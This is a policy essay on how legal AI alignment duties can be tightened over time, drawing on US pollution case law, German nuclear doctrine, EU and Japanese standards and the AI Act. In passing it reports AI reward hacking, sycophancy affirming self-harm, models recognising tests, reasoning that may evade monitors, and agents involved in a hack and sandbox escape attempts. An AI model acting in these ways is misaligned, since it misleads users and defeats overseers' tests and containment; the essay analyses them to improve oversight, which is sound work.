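# How AI safety duties can be updated as alignment science matures

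## Why a duty written for immature alignment methods needs a way to change

AI alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals and respects the limits that its developers and users intend. Governments have begun to place legal duties on the developers of the most capable systems, and some of these duties concern alignment. They may require a developer to look for dangerous behaviour in a model, reduce it, and show a regulator or the public that it has done so. The methods for doing this are young and change quickly. A duty worded to suit them may fit badly three years later, and legislatures rarely pass a new statute that often.

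Other fields of law already have procedures for changing a duty after enactment. Some statutes refer to the "state of the art" instead of a fixed technique. Others require a review by a set date, give an executive body the power to amend details, or expire unless the legislature renews them. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that deplete the ozone layer, lets its parties tighten existing controls by a decision that binds all of them without ratification. It is an open question whether any such procedure can tighten an AI safety duty as alignment methods improve, without a new statute and without letting the regulated firms steer the change (regulatory capture).

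### What alignment methods can establish

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, notes that scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's leading systems have. Most alignment research therefore pursues the narrower aim of making systems behave as intended. A law has the same limit. It can require a model to behave well under examination, but the model may do so for reasons that stop applying once the examination ends.

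Developers shape a model's behaviour mainly through training. They filter the text it learns from, then adjust it with feedback that rewards the answers they prefer. The reward is only a stand-in for what the developer wants, and a model can learn to earn it in unwanted ways. A chatbot rewarded for agreeable answers may learn to pander to each user's opinions. Casper and Mindermann cite a case in which a system wrote "let's hack" and then produced code that passed its tests without solving the intended problems. Training can improve behaviour a good deal, but training alone doesn't show that the improvement extends to situations the developer never examined.

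Behavioural tests are meant to supply that evidence. Testers set the model tasks or try to provoke harmful conduct (red-teaming), and record what it does. The model may be capable of worse than anything they find. In April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly failed to pick up excessive sycophancy in its model GPT-4o, which went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. A harder problem is that some models can recognise a test and behave differently because of it, which is known as evaluation awareness. When Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model remarked so often that it was being evaluated that Apollo concluded its tests could not offer reliable evidence of alignment. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with expert advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, finds that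 such behaviour is becoming more common and warns that dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

Researchers can also use interpretability techniques to study a model's internal activity for signs of what it represents as true. In principle, this could reveal when a model's statements don't match what it represents as true. Developers have used these techniques to supplement the alignment evaluations of some leading systems, but it is unclear how much they add in practice.

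Many models also write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A person or a second AI system can check this text for signs of trouble, but the check works only while the written reasoning stays readable and honest. Casper and Mindermann list keeping it that way among the research priorities, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to guarantee it.

Engineers of jet engines and nuclear reactors can put numerical bounds on the likelihood of failure. Mathematical verification might one day do something similar for AI, but with current models and methods it cannot give strong assurance about how a leading system will behave. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but it helps less if they can all miss the same problem. For example, a model that recognises a test may both behave well and write reassuring reasoning during it.

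These weaknesses have outlasted several generations of models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal for licensing and safety standards, listed state-of-the-art alignment techniques among the stricter requirements that the most capable models might warrant in future. It called such practices "nascent". Three years later, Casper and Mindermann judge that current tests still cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. Methods have improved since 2023, but developers must now use them on more capable models.

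### The four parts of a duty

A duty has four parts that can be tightened: its scope (which developers and models it covers), its stringency (how much it requires of them), the form of proof it accepts, and the consequence for failing. Suppose a legislature requires developers to test a model for hidden misaligned behaviour before release. Each part of this duty could start out modest and become stricter later.

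| Part | First version | Tighter version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Models whose training took more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a training run) | The same models, plus smaller ones with similar abilities |
| Stringency | One round of tests of the developer's choosing | Repeated tests during training, in settings the model cannot easily tell from ordinary use |
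| Accepted proof | The developer's own written summary | Replication by an independent tester with access to the model's internals |
| Consequence of failing | The developer publishes the result | The developer may not release the model until it has fixed the fault and passed a new test |

Each change requires different evidence. To widen the scope, a regulator needs to know which models are dangerous. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025), a set of comments on the state's plans for AI policy, explains that a numerical threshold becomes outdated fastest here. More efficient algorithms, or training a small model to imitate a large one, can put dangerous abilities below the threshold, while some models above it turn out to pose few or manageable risks. To raise the stringency, the regulator needs to know that developers can run the harder test.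 To change the accepted proof, it needs to know that the new method measures what it claims to.

Raising the consequence of failing a test requires more mature science than any other change to a duty. In an invented example, 10 of 100 models are misaligned, and a test flags 8 of them along with 9 of the 90 sound ones, so fewer than half of the 17 flagged models are misaligned. A regulator can tolerate these errors if failure only means publishing a result. But if failure blocks release, nine developers lose a sound product, and the two misaligned models that the test missed are released with an official pass. Where models can recognise the test, it will tend to miss the very models it was meant to catch. There is therefore a case for requiring an immature test early with only a light consequence, and raising the consequence when the error rates justify it. This is possible only if the law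 allows the consequence to change separately from the test requirement.

### The timing problem

A legislature that fixes the details early risks locking in a weak method. According to Casper and Mindermann, developers regularly improve on, game and saturate new benchmarks, the standardised tests of AI models. A statute that named one of these tests would still require it after it had stopped distinguishing good models from bad. In an earlier example, one scientist, Kehoe, dominated research on environmental lead in the 1930s, and according to Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, his findings came to determine an erroneous limit for safe exposure.

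Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. Some of that harm may be impossible to correct later. For example, once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy and alter them, and no later rule can recall the copies.

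If legislators set the bar very high now, for instance by requiring developers to *prove* that a model is aligned, no developer could meet it. The regulator would then have to stop every release or accept something less than proof, most likely paperwork. This has happened in environmental law. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, observes that technology assessments and environmental impact assessments rarely guided decisions about risk in advance, because the confident knowledge they needed did not exist. Instead, they addressed easier questions or "degraded into largely procedural requirements". An alignment duty could likewise produce longer reports each year without improving knowledge of the models.

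David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the general form of the problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes his shortest statement of it: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered the design and use of cars, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time the damage was obvious, too much else depended on the car for governments to change it easily.

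Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to correct, since he did not think better forecasting would solve this problem. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, if the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and if they can undo it at little expense. He was writing about technologies, but the test also applies fairly well to statutes. A duty is easy to correct if a regulator soon learns that a required method does not work, if not too much depended on that method, and if the method can be replaced without new legislation.

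Croy's objection also applies here. Ease of correction costs money, and nobody can say how much to spend on it early in a technology's life, when it is supposed to be most valuable. An updatable duty requires staff to monitor the science, and it leaves firms uncertain because they must plan around rules that may change. Croy concludes that some ability to predict is indispensable, and that most technologies fall somewhere between ignorance and knowledge that arrives too late. Alignment testing seems to fall there too, since researchers know a fair amount about how particular tests fail but cannot say which test will eventually succeed.

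Experience since 1980 also counts against the bleakest reading of Collingridge. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that industrial democracies have controlled many technological risks rather well, often with regulation that lagged and then caught up, as with polluting cars. Control has worked best where the causes of harm were already familiar, or where a few competent operators ran standardised systems with several layers of protection, as in civil aviation and nuclear power. Frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, comes from a small number of large developers, which helps. But its designs change too quickly for operating experience to build up, and the article counts newly identified causes of risk and loosely defined capabilities among the hard cases. Late regulation is also tolerable only where the damage is reversible. The timing problem may still be soluble for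 alignment, but a slow updating procedure is unlikely to work well.

### The AI Act and SB 53

Most of the AI examples below come from two laws. One is the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, which sets stricter rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. To show that they comply, they may rely on a code of practice drafted outside the legislature.

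California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law does not prescribe a particular alignment method, so what the duty requires in practice depends heavily on who decides the details and how often they revise them.

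### Five questions for any updating procedure

Arnold and Bernardo name three obstacles to updating an AI law: firms fear surprises, legislators fear that an agency will stretch its powers, and agencies may lack the knowledge to update well. They suggest predictable reviews, a stated purpose that limits what an update may do, and a competent body with the data and expert advice to make the update. Their advice mainly concerns which models a law covers, but the same concerns apply to the other three parts of a duty. These concerns lead to five questions to ask about every procedure.

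1. Who may act? The power may lie with a legislature, a regulator, an expert panel or the parties to a treaty. Skladany, in *Adaptive AI Laws*, proposes rules that take effect by themselves when AI reaches some stated condition, in which case the power lies with whoever measures the condition.

2. On what evidence? A procedure may call for a published method, independent replication, a record of use in industry, or nothing in particular. If the evidence comes only from the regulated firms, they can influence the result without ever opposing an update.

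3. How fast? The relevant interval runs from the first sound evidence that a better method exists to the day developers must use it. It includes consultation, drafting, possible vetoes and the notice that firms need, so a power that looks quick on paper may take years to use.

4. In which direction? Some procedures permit only stricter rules and others allow loosening too. Loosening has legitimate uses, such as dropping a test that has proved worthless or releasing harmless models from the duty, but it also gives firms something to lobby for.

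5. What happens if nobody acts? The old rule may continue, lapse, or give way to a stricter one that the legislature wrote in advance. The answer determines who gains from delay: where a weak duty simply stays in force, a firm that dislikes the stronger version has only to slow the process down.

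## When an alignment method is proven enough to require by law

Whatever procedure a legislature uses to update a duty, someone must eventually decide that a new method works well enough to require. US courts dealt with a similar problem in the 1970s, after Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to base pollution limits on the best equipment, some of which hardly anyone had used yet.

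### "Adequately demonstrated" technology

The 1970 version of section 111 of the Clean Air Act required the EPA to limit emissions from new and modified plants. Each limit had to match what was "achievable through the application of the best system of emission reduction" that the agency found to be "adequately demonstrated", taking cost into account. The agency therefore had to find both that the equipment worked and that a plant using it could meet the limit. Manufacturers challenged both findings in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviews these limits.

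In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit reviewed an EPA rule that limited dust from cement kilns to 0.30 pounds per ton of material fed into the kiln. The manufacturers suggested that the EPA could not call a technology demonstrated unless some existing plant met the limit. The court disagreed, because section 111 of the Clean Air Act sets standards for plants that firms have yet to build. The EPA could project from existing technology, though not by "crystal ball" inquiry, and it had less room to project when a rule took effect at once, as this one did.

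The EPA's evidence was thin, resting mainly on a test of one kiln at a Pennsylvania plant reputed to be among the twelve best controlled in the country. The kiln emitted 0.20 pounds per ton. It used the dry process, while most American cement plants used the wet process (110 wet and 69 dry in 1967). No sampling run lasted more than 30 minutes, but the rule required compliance to be measured over two hours. A contractor's handwritten note said the plant was limiting production because its filter was too small, but compliance tests had to take place at full output. One manufacturer sent the data to an engineer, who recalculated the emissions as about 0.404 pounds per ton, well over the limit.

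The judges said that they were not competent to decide whether the engineer was right. They sent the matter back to the EPA because the agency had released the details of its tests only after the rule was final, and had then failed to answer him. The agency reconsidered, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the limits in *Portland Cement Ass'n v. Train* in May 1975. The demand for better evidence did not defeat the rule, but the dispute lasted until nearly three and a half years after the rule was adopted. Developers could release and replace several generations of AI models in that time.

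A few months after the first cement ruling, the D.C. Circuit's *Essex Chemical Corporation v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) defined an adequately demonstrated system as one that is "reasonably reliable, reasonably efficient" and does not impose exorbitant expense or excessive environmental harm. The case concerned sulfuric acid plants, which the EPA had limited to 4.0 pounds of sulfur dioxide per ton of acid. In the agency's tests, the only American plant with the new equipment emitted less than 2.0 pounds. But the plant was running at about 52% of capacity, and the court gave the tests very little weight.

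The court upheld the limit of 4.0 pounds based on the operator's own data, even though the best plant in the country missed it on average. Nineteen readings taken there near full capacity averaged about 4.6 pounds, but on three occasions the plant recorded 4.0 or less. The court found the limit reasonable because Congress had wanted new plants controlled as far as practicable and the readings showed that the equipment could reach 4.0.

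The same equipment did not count as demonstrated for plants that make acid from industrial waste, because the EPA had no data on its use there. The agency relied instead on a chemical scrubber, which had performed well near full capacity at the one site that had it. However, the scrubber produced up to 52 pounds of liquid waste per ton of acid, and the agency had not seriously considered where the waste would go. The court sent this part of the rule back to the agency, because a device could meet the emission limit and still not be the "best" system if it moved the pollution from the air to the water.

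The D.C. Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981) went furthest in allowing the EPA to demand more than anyone had achieved. Power stations burning high-sulfur coal had to remove 90% of the sulfur dioxide, partly by washing the coal first. The EPA calculated that their scrubbers needed a long-term median removal rate of 92%. No commercial scrubber of the relevant type had reached that rate. The closest had a median of 88.8%, but the data covered only 15% of a six-month test because the scrubber was malfunctioning the rest of the time. A small pilot plant had reached 88.6%.

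Scrubbers with stronger chemicals or coal that was easier to scrub had done better, and the EPA's lawyers defended 92% as an intermediate level among all these results. The utilities replied that if one baseball player bats .400 and another .302, that does not mean every player can bat .350. The court agreed that the agency could not justify the standard by choosing a level between results from unlike cases, but it upheld the standard on other grounds. Engineering reports explained in detail how design changes would improve performance, short trials of some changes had exceeded 92%, and nine of twelve equipment vendors routinely guaranteed 90%. The court held that a projection was acceptable if substantial evidence showed that the improvements were feasible and would deliver the required result.

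The court also noticed that the data were sparse because few plants had needed to attempt such high removal rates under the old rule. Evidence that a demanding method works may appear only after someone requires it. If lawmakers wait for an alignment method to be demonstrated, and developers have no reason to demonstrate it, they could wait a long time. Another reason to require an immature test early, with only a light consequence, is that the requirement produces the missing data.

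### Whether the test measures the right thing

The air pollution cases are mostly about whether firms can meet a limit. For an alignment test, the first question is whether the result is evidence of how the model will behave in use. Toxicology has a more suitable procedure for answering that question. Before regulators accept a new test for harmful chemicals, such as one that uses cells in place of live animals, they expect its backers to validate it. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that publishes test guidelines for chemicals, and ICCVAM, a committee of US federal agencies, both look for reliability and relevance.

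A reliable test gives the same result when a laboratory repeats it and when other laboratories try it. In a typical trial, several laboratories test the same chemicals, labelled only with codes so that nobody running the test knows which ones are toxic. A relevant test gives results that correspond to the effect regulators care about, for the kinds of chemicals they intend to test. A method may be valid for one class of chemicals and useless for another, so it is always validated for a particular purpose.

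In the cement case, the EPA had limited dust by weight and had also limited the smoke's opacity to 10%, as judged by eye by trained inspectors. In an earlier government trial of this method, six inspectors looked at a plume with a known opacity of zero. All six saw some opacity, and three put it above 20%. When they looked at a plume of 20%, five rated it too high, two of them at almost 40%. The D.C. Circuit did not treat this trial as decisive, but it required the EPA to show that inspectors could judge 10% with reasonable accuracy. The court distinguished between using a method to spot possible violations and making the method itself the standard.

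An alignment law needs to distinguish between the uses of a test, since a test too crude to justify blocking a release may still be good enough to choose which models to study more closely. Whoever declares a method proven should therefore say what use it is proven for.

Section 111 produces a numerical emission limit, which a plant may meet with any equipment that works. Alignment is harder to regulate because it has no agreed unit of measurement, so a law is likely to define "aligned" as whatever the prescribed test detects. The D.C. Circuit accepted a definition of this kind for acid mist in *Essex*, over the manufacturers' objection. But an AI model, unlike acid droplets, may behave differently when it is being tested.

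### What to ask of an alignment test

A validator can estimate a test's error rates by trying it on models with known faults. Researchers can deliberately train a fault into a model, such as a habit of sabotaging code in certain circumstances, and give it to testers along with sound models, without revealing which is which. Smoke inspectors can be tested in a similar way, on plumes of known opacity. Using more models makes the estimate more precise. If a test catches 8 faulty models out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 44% to 97%. If it catches 80 out of 100, the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%. When the EPA based a limit for cement plants on one test, a researcher whose government study it had relied on objected and suggested about three successful tests for each variation of the process.

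A fault that researchers plant in a model may be easier to find than one that arises unnoticed in ordinary training, so error rates measured with planted faults may be too low. These estimates are still much better than having none.

Outsiders should also be able to repeat the result, which requires the raw data. In *Essex*, the EPA claimed that the acid plant's emissions at full load were "consistently less" than 4.0 pounds, but the D.C. Circuit could see from the operator's figures that this was an exaggeration. Full disclosure is harder for AI, because developers could train their models on any test questions a regulator publishes. A workable compromise might be to publish the procedure and error rates, keep the questions from developers, and let independent testers run the test. Those testers may have a commercial interest in the test if they sell it. In *Costle*, the D.C. Circuit treated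 the vendors' support as informative but said it would not have been decisive alone.

Test results from a small model, or from last year's, may also fail to carry over to larger or newer models, just as a reading from an acid plant at half capacity may not hold at full capacity. Results from a chatbot that answers single questions may not apply to an agent that works for hours with software tools, much as tests on dry-process kilns revealed little about wet ones. The EPA faced this problem with dry scrubbing, a promising new technique that engineers had tested only on high-alkaline coal. Half of the national reserves were low-alkaline coal, and the D.C. Circuit did not consider the technique adequately demonstrated.

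In the cement case, a longer period before a rule took effect would have let the EPA project further, because equipment would have had time to improve. With an alignment test, a long lead time gives AI developers a chance to learn the test, but their models may also change so much that the test no longer works on them. The validator should therefore repeat the trials on current models shortly before the duty begins.

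Finally, the validator has to consider evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Pollution tests can also give a misleading picture, as when the EPA's contractor sampled a cement plant only during normal operation and left out interruptions caused by leaking filter bags and broken equipment. But people chose those conditions, and readers of the contractor's report could see what they were. A model that recognises a test may change its own behaviour, and the record may not show it. Testers can count how often a model remarks that it is being evaluated and compare its conduct in tests with its conduct in ordinary use, but a model that says nothing about a test may still have noticed it.

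### What a pass shows

Suppose 1,000 models take a test and 50 of them (5%) have a serious fault. The test detects 80% of faulty models and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. It therefore flags 40 of the faulty models and passes the other 10. Of the 950 sound models, it flags 95 and passes 855. Of the 865 models that pass, 10 (about 1.2%) are faulty.

In general, if b is the share of models that are faulty, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of passing models that are faulty is

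b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f)].

The table applies this formula to some variations. In the cases with recognition, half of the faulty models recognise the test and always pass. In the cases with two tests, the tests are assumed to err independently, except that a model that recognises one also recognises the other.

| Case | Faulty before testing | Faulty among those that pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
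| One test | 5% | 1.2% |
| One test, more faulty models | 40% | 12.9% |
| One test, with recognition | 5% | 3.4% |
| Two tests, model must pass both | 5% | 0.3% |
| Two tests, with recognition | 5% | 3.3% |

The same certificate means something different when 40% of models are faulty, and nobody knows the true share for frontier models. A regulator can partly avoid this problem by looking at how much a pass changes the odds that a model is faulty. In the first case, a pass divides those odds by 4.5 (0.9 divided by 0.2), whatever they were beforehand. When models recognize the test, detection falls to 40% and a pass divides the odds by only 1.5.

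A second test helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first test's, but hardly at all if the same models can evade both. So a law that requires "multiple methods" should also require someone to check that the methods fail on different models.

False alarms again limit how heavy the consequence of failing can be: in the first case, 95 of the 135 flagged models are sound.

### What developers reported in 2026

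In 2026 OpenAI described how it was trying to judge such evidence for its own models, partly by using safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is safe enough for use in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries have long used them. If the law required a safety case rather than a particular test, a developer could replace a weak method with a better one without waiting for the law to change. The reviewer would then have to decide whether the new evidence supports the argument.

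In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company called safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. The guidelines did not cover internal or public deployment.

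OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a process already in use. The company has introduced safety cases and requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The company concedes that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". While it trains and studies a model, it relies heavily on security and on sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to restrict what the model can reach. It believes frontier training should take place without live internet access.

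These are a company's statements about its own work. They include no detection or false-alarm rates, and a regulator could not base a binding test on them under a standard like the one in the cement case. The admission that alignment is not yet dependable is more credible because it does little to advertise the product, but a developer could later cite it as proof that a stricter duty is unachievable.

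Given the two findings under section 111, a law could probably require developers now to write a safety case and submit it for review. A large developer reports that it already prepares such cases. On present evidence, a duty to match the rigour of a nuclear safety case does not look achievable. A legislature could adopt the first duty and leave how strong the argument must be to a later finding.

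OpenAI's September guidelines also recommended that developers track whether models recognise tests and set "blocking thresholds", The Indian Express reports. These are presumably levels of recognition at which work must stop. A law could use a similar threshold to decide when a test result counts. If a model recognised more than a stated share of the test scenarios, its pass would be void and the developer would need other evidence. That share would be hard to set, because testers can count only the recognition they can detect.

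The other recommendation is that automated graders, the programs that score a model's work during training, should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that it does not learn to evade monitoring of that reasoning. Training that rewards innocent-looking reasoning might improve a model's test results while making the reasoning less useful to monitors. Similarly, the acid plant scrubber cleaned the air but left liquid waste. Before a law requires a training method, somebody should measure its side effects on other safeguards. OpenAI says that during training and before deployment it evaluates monitorability, meaning how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A law could require developers to report that measurement alongside the alignment results.

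### When a method stops working

An alignment method may not work as well next year, because the models change, whereas a scrubber that removes 90% of the sulfur from a certain coal should do about as well if its owner maintains it. This problem has already come up with containment. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were involved in a hack of the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI concluded that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It rebuilt its research systems and now has teams of its strongest models try to break out of them. Unlike a fixed list of checks, this test gets harder as the models improve.

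Behavioural tests can become less reliable without any such incident, as Apollo Research's trouble with Claude 4.6 suggests. In the invented example, the detection rate fell from 80% to 40% because models recognised the test, although the test had not changed. The number of models that passed rose from 865 to 885, so a regulator who watched only the pass rate would have wrongly concluded that safety had improved slightly.

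A finding that an alignment method works should be dated and specify the kind of model it applies to. When a new generation of models arrives, the responsible body, whether a regulator or a scientific panel, should repeat the trials that test the method on models with known faults. It also needs the power to withdraw a method quickly. If withdrawal leaves no valid test, the law should say what developers must do in the meantime, such as keeping the model under tighter containment and monitoring. Any ban on weakening the duty must allow for these changes, or it could force developers to keep using a test that no longer works. A law that requires "state-of-the-art" methods avoids naming one, but somebody must still decide which methods no longer work.

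A law should also leave room for methods that are not yet proven. In *Costle*, the EPA set a lower minimum of 70% removal for low-sulfur coal, partly so that dry scrubbing could develop. The D.C. Circuit allowed this because the standard was justified even without the new technique. The court would have been reluctant to accept a lower requirement on the promise of dry scrubbing alone, and it said it would scrutinize a rule more closely the more an emerging technology had influenced it.

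Section 111 also let the EPA grant a waiver to an individual plant that wanted to try an innovative system, if the system promised greater emission cuts or equal cuts at lower cost. An alignment law could let a developer substitute a new test on similar terms. The developer would have to show that, on current models, the new test detects at least as many of the known faults as the required test, with no more false alarms. An independent tester should choose the faulty models for this comparison, since a developer could pick the faults its own test finds most easily.

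## Duties tied to the state of the art, and the codes that define it

A legislature can also require developers to use the best current practice instead of naming a method. Under such a state-of-the-art clause, a developer's duty changes whenever practice improves, without an amendment to the law. For alignment, the value of the clause depends on who decides what the best practice is and how far beyond ordinary practice the clause requires developers to go.

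### Three standards in the Kalkar case

Germany's Atomic Energy Act allowed the authorities to license a reactor only if the operator took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". In December 1972 they granted a first permit to build a fast breeder, a reactor that produces plutonium, at Kalkar. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. An administrative court thought that parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology, and the question went to the German Federal Constitutional Court. The court upheld the open wording in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978).

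A law may refer to "generally recognized technical rules", in which case the authority only has to find out what most practitioners accept. This standard is easy to apply but lags behind the technology. A law that refers to the "state of the art" keeps up better because it doesn't require general recognition or practical confirmation, but authorities and courts find the facts harder to establish. The Atomic Energy Act went further by referring to existing scientific knowledge.

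The "best available techniques" standard in European environmental law is close to the German "state of the art". A technique counts as available if firms in the relevant industry could use it at full scale and at a cost they could afford, even if few of them do.

The three formulas would bring a new alignment test into the law at different times.

| Wording | What the authority must establish | When a new alignment test would become mandatory |
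| --- | --- | --- |
| Generally recognised rules | What most practitioners accept | Once most developers use it |
| State of the art, or best available techniques | What the leading firms can do | Once a few developers have shown that it works on large models |
| Existing scientific knowledge | What scientists consider necessary | Once sound research shows the need for it, perhaps before anyone can run it at scale |

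Under the scientific formula in German nuclear law, the authority must refuse a licence if science shows that a precaution is necessary and engineers cannot yet provide it. The other two formulas never require more than the best firms can already do, so a developer could satisfy them with a model that is still dangerous. Applied to alignment today, the scientific formula would require proof no developer can provide.

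The German Federal Constitutional Court accepted that open wording shifts work from parliament to the authorities and judges, who have to make up a "regulatory deficit". It still preferred open wording, because rigid rules would hold back both technical progress and safety, and parliament would otherwise have to adopt impractical rules or none. The court also thought the executive was better equipped than parliament to keep adjusting safety measures. It called the result a "dynamic protection of fundamental rights" and held that the tolerable probability of an accident shrinks as the possible harm grows.

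Parliament still had to decide for itself whether to permit nuclear energy at all, and it might have to reconsider if unexpected dangers appeared. By the same reasoning, a legislature could leave alignment methods open but should decide for itself which developers a duty covers and whether failure can block a release.

However, the judgment concerned a licence, so a German authority applied the formula before anyone could run the reactor. Neither the AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires a licence, so the developer is the first to interpret any such clause, and a regulator might not examine that interpretation until the model is in use.

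### Europe's reference documents for industrial plants

The European Union applies the best-available-techniques standard to about 50,000 industrial installations under its 2010 Industrial Emissions Directive. For each industry, a European Commission office in Seville runs a technical working group of experts from national governments, companies, environmental organisations and the Commission. The group first agrees which pollutants and processes matter. Plants then fill in questionnaires about their equipment, costs and measured emissions, and the office uses these data to draft a reference document for the group to criticise.

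The part with legal force is a set of conclusions, which give the range of emissions that plants achieve for the main pollutants with the best available techniques. A forum of governments, industry and environmental groups gives its opinion, a committee of member states votes, and the Commission adopts the conclusions as a binding decision. National authorities then have four years to revise existing plants' permits and make sure the plants comply. A permit may not normally allow emissions above the top of the range. An authority can make an exception where a plant's location or technical characteristics would make the cost disproportionate, but it must publish its reasons.

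The conclusions for large combustion plants, which are mostly power stations, tightened the duty. The directive allowed existing large coal plants to emit 200 milligrams of sulfur dioxide per cubic metre of flue gas. For the main type of large coal boiler, the conclusions set a range of 10 to 130 milligrams as a yearly average.

The revision took almost ten years, nearly six of them before publication. The working group met in October 2011, member states voted in April 2017, the Commission published the conclusions that August, and plants had until August 2021 to comply. Poland challenged the decision, and in January 2021 the EU's General Court annulled it because the Commission had applied the wrong voting rule. The court left the decision in force for up to a year, and the Commission adopted it again in November 2021.

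It is hard to say how much this procedure has improved Europe's air. Sulfur dioxide from large combustion plants fell by well over half in the decade after 2004, but older fixed limits and the decline of coal explain much of the fall, and the new conclusions came later. National authorities also tended to pick the weakest limit that a range allowed. In 2024 the EU amended the directive to require the strictest limit that each plant can achieve. Anyone who writes a range into an alignment duty should specify from the start which end is binding.

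A regulator of AI could copy the data collection. Every developer would run the same tests and report the results on a common form, and rival developers and outside researchers could dispute them. The ten-year timetable is less suitable for AI. The public has had chatbots built on large language models for less than ten years, and a test chosen at the first meeting might be useless by the last.

### Japan's Top Runner programme

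Since 1999, Japan has based its energy efficiency targets for cars, appliances and office equipment on the most efficient products on the market. A committee advising the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, with members from universities, manufacturers and consumer groups, divides each product into classes, so that a large television does not have to match a small one. In each class, it finds the most efficient model on sale, excluding those that depend on unusual technology. It then allows for expected technical progress and sets a target, usually for three to ten years later.

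By that year, the sales-weighted average efficiency of a manufacturer's products in the class must reach the target. If a manufacturer falls short, the ministry can advise it to improve, publish its name and finally order it to comply. The committee can then look at the market again and base the next target on the new best model, without any change to the law.

The ministry reported these gains from the first round of targets.

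| Product | Period (fiscal years) | Gain expected | Gain achieved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Room air conditioners | 1997–2004 | 66.1% | 67.8% |
| Refrigerators | 1998–2004 | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| Televisions (cathode-ray tube) | 1997–2003 | 16.4% | 25.7% |
| Computers | 1997–2005 | 83.0% | 99.1% |

These figures compare products with their predecessors and do not isolate the effect of the programme. Computers would have become far more efficient without it. Where manufacturers beat a target by a wide margin, as with refrigerators, the target may have been too easy. The refrigerator improvement was also measured with a test that gave consumption far below what households actually used, which led Japan to revise the test in 2006.

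This weakness is worse in alignment tests because a model may recognise the test, so a Top Runner programme for alignment would first need a validated test. It would also have to replace the sales-weighted average with a target that every model must reach, because a well-behaved model does not offset a dangerous one the way an efficient refrigerator offsets a wasteful one. A developer that expects its best result to become next year's minimum also has a reason to withhold that result.

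Even so, Top Runner suggests that one statute can tighten a duty repeatedly, within a few years each time, if it fixes the formula and takes the number from the market.

### The wording of the AI Act

The AI Act contains versions of two of the Kalkar formulas. High-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must meet the Act's requirements in a way that takes account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". This is close to the German formula based on rules that most practitioners accept. For systemic-risk models, Article 55 omits "generally acknowledged". It requires developers to evaluate these models with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including through adversarial testing (red-teaming).

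The phrase applies only to evaluation. For the other duties in Article 55, such as reducing systemic risks, the Act does not say how advanced a developer's measures must be. A better test for hidden misalignment therefore makes the evaluation duty stricter under its existing wording, while a better training method makes the duty to reduce risk stricter only if a regulator interprets that duty to require it. The word "standardised" weakens this effect for the newest tests, because they have rarely had time to become standards.

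### How the Code of Practice defines the state of the art

The Code of Practice fills in much of what Article 55 leaves open. Its Safety and Security chapter, which is voluntary to sign, applies to systemic-risk models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines "best practice" as what providers of such models accept at a given time as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks. It defines the "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice".

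The distinction strongly affects who controls the duty. If developers only had to follow best practice, they would set the standard themselves through the practices they accept, and it could fall if they all relaxed together. The forefront of research, by contrast, includes work by universities and independent laboratories, which developers do not control. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reads the chapter's first commitment as requiring developers to exceed best practice.

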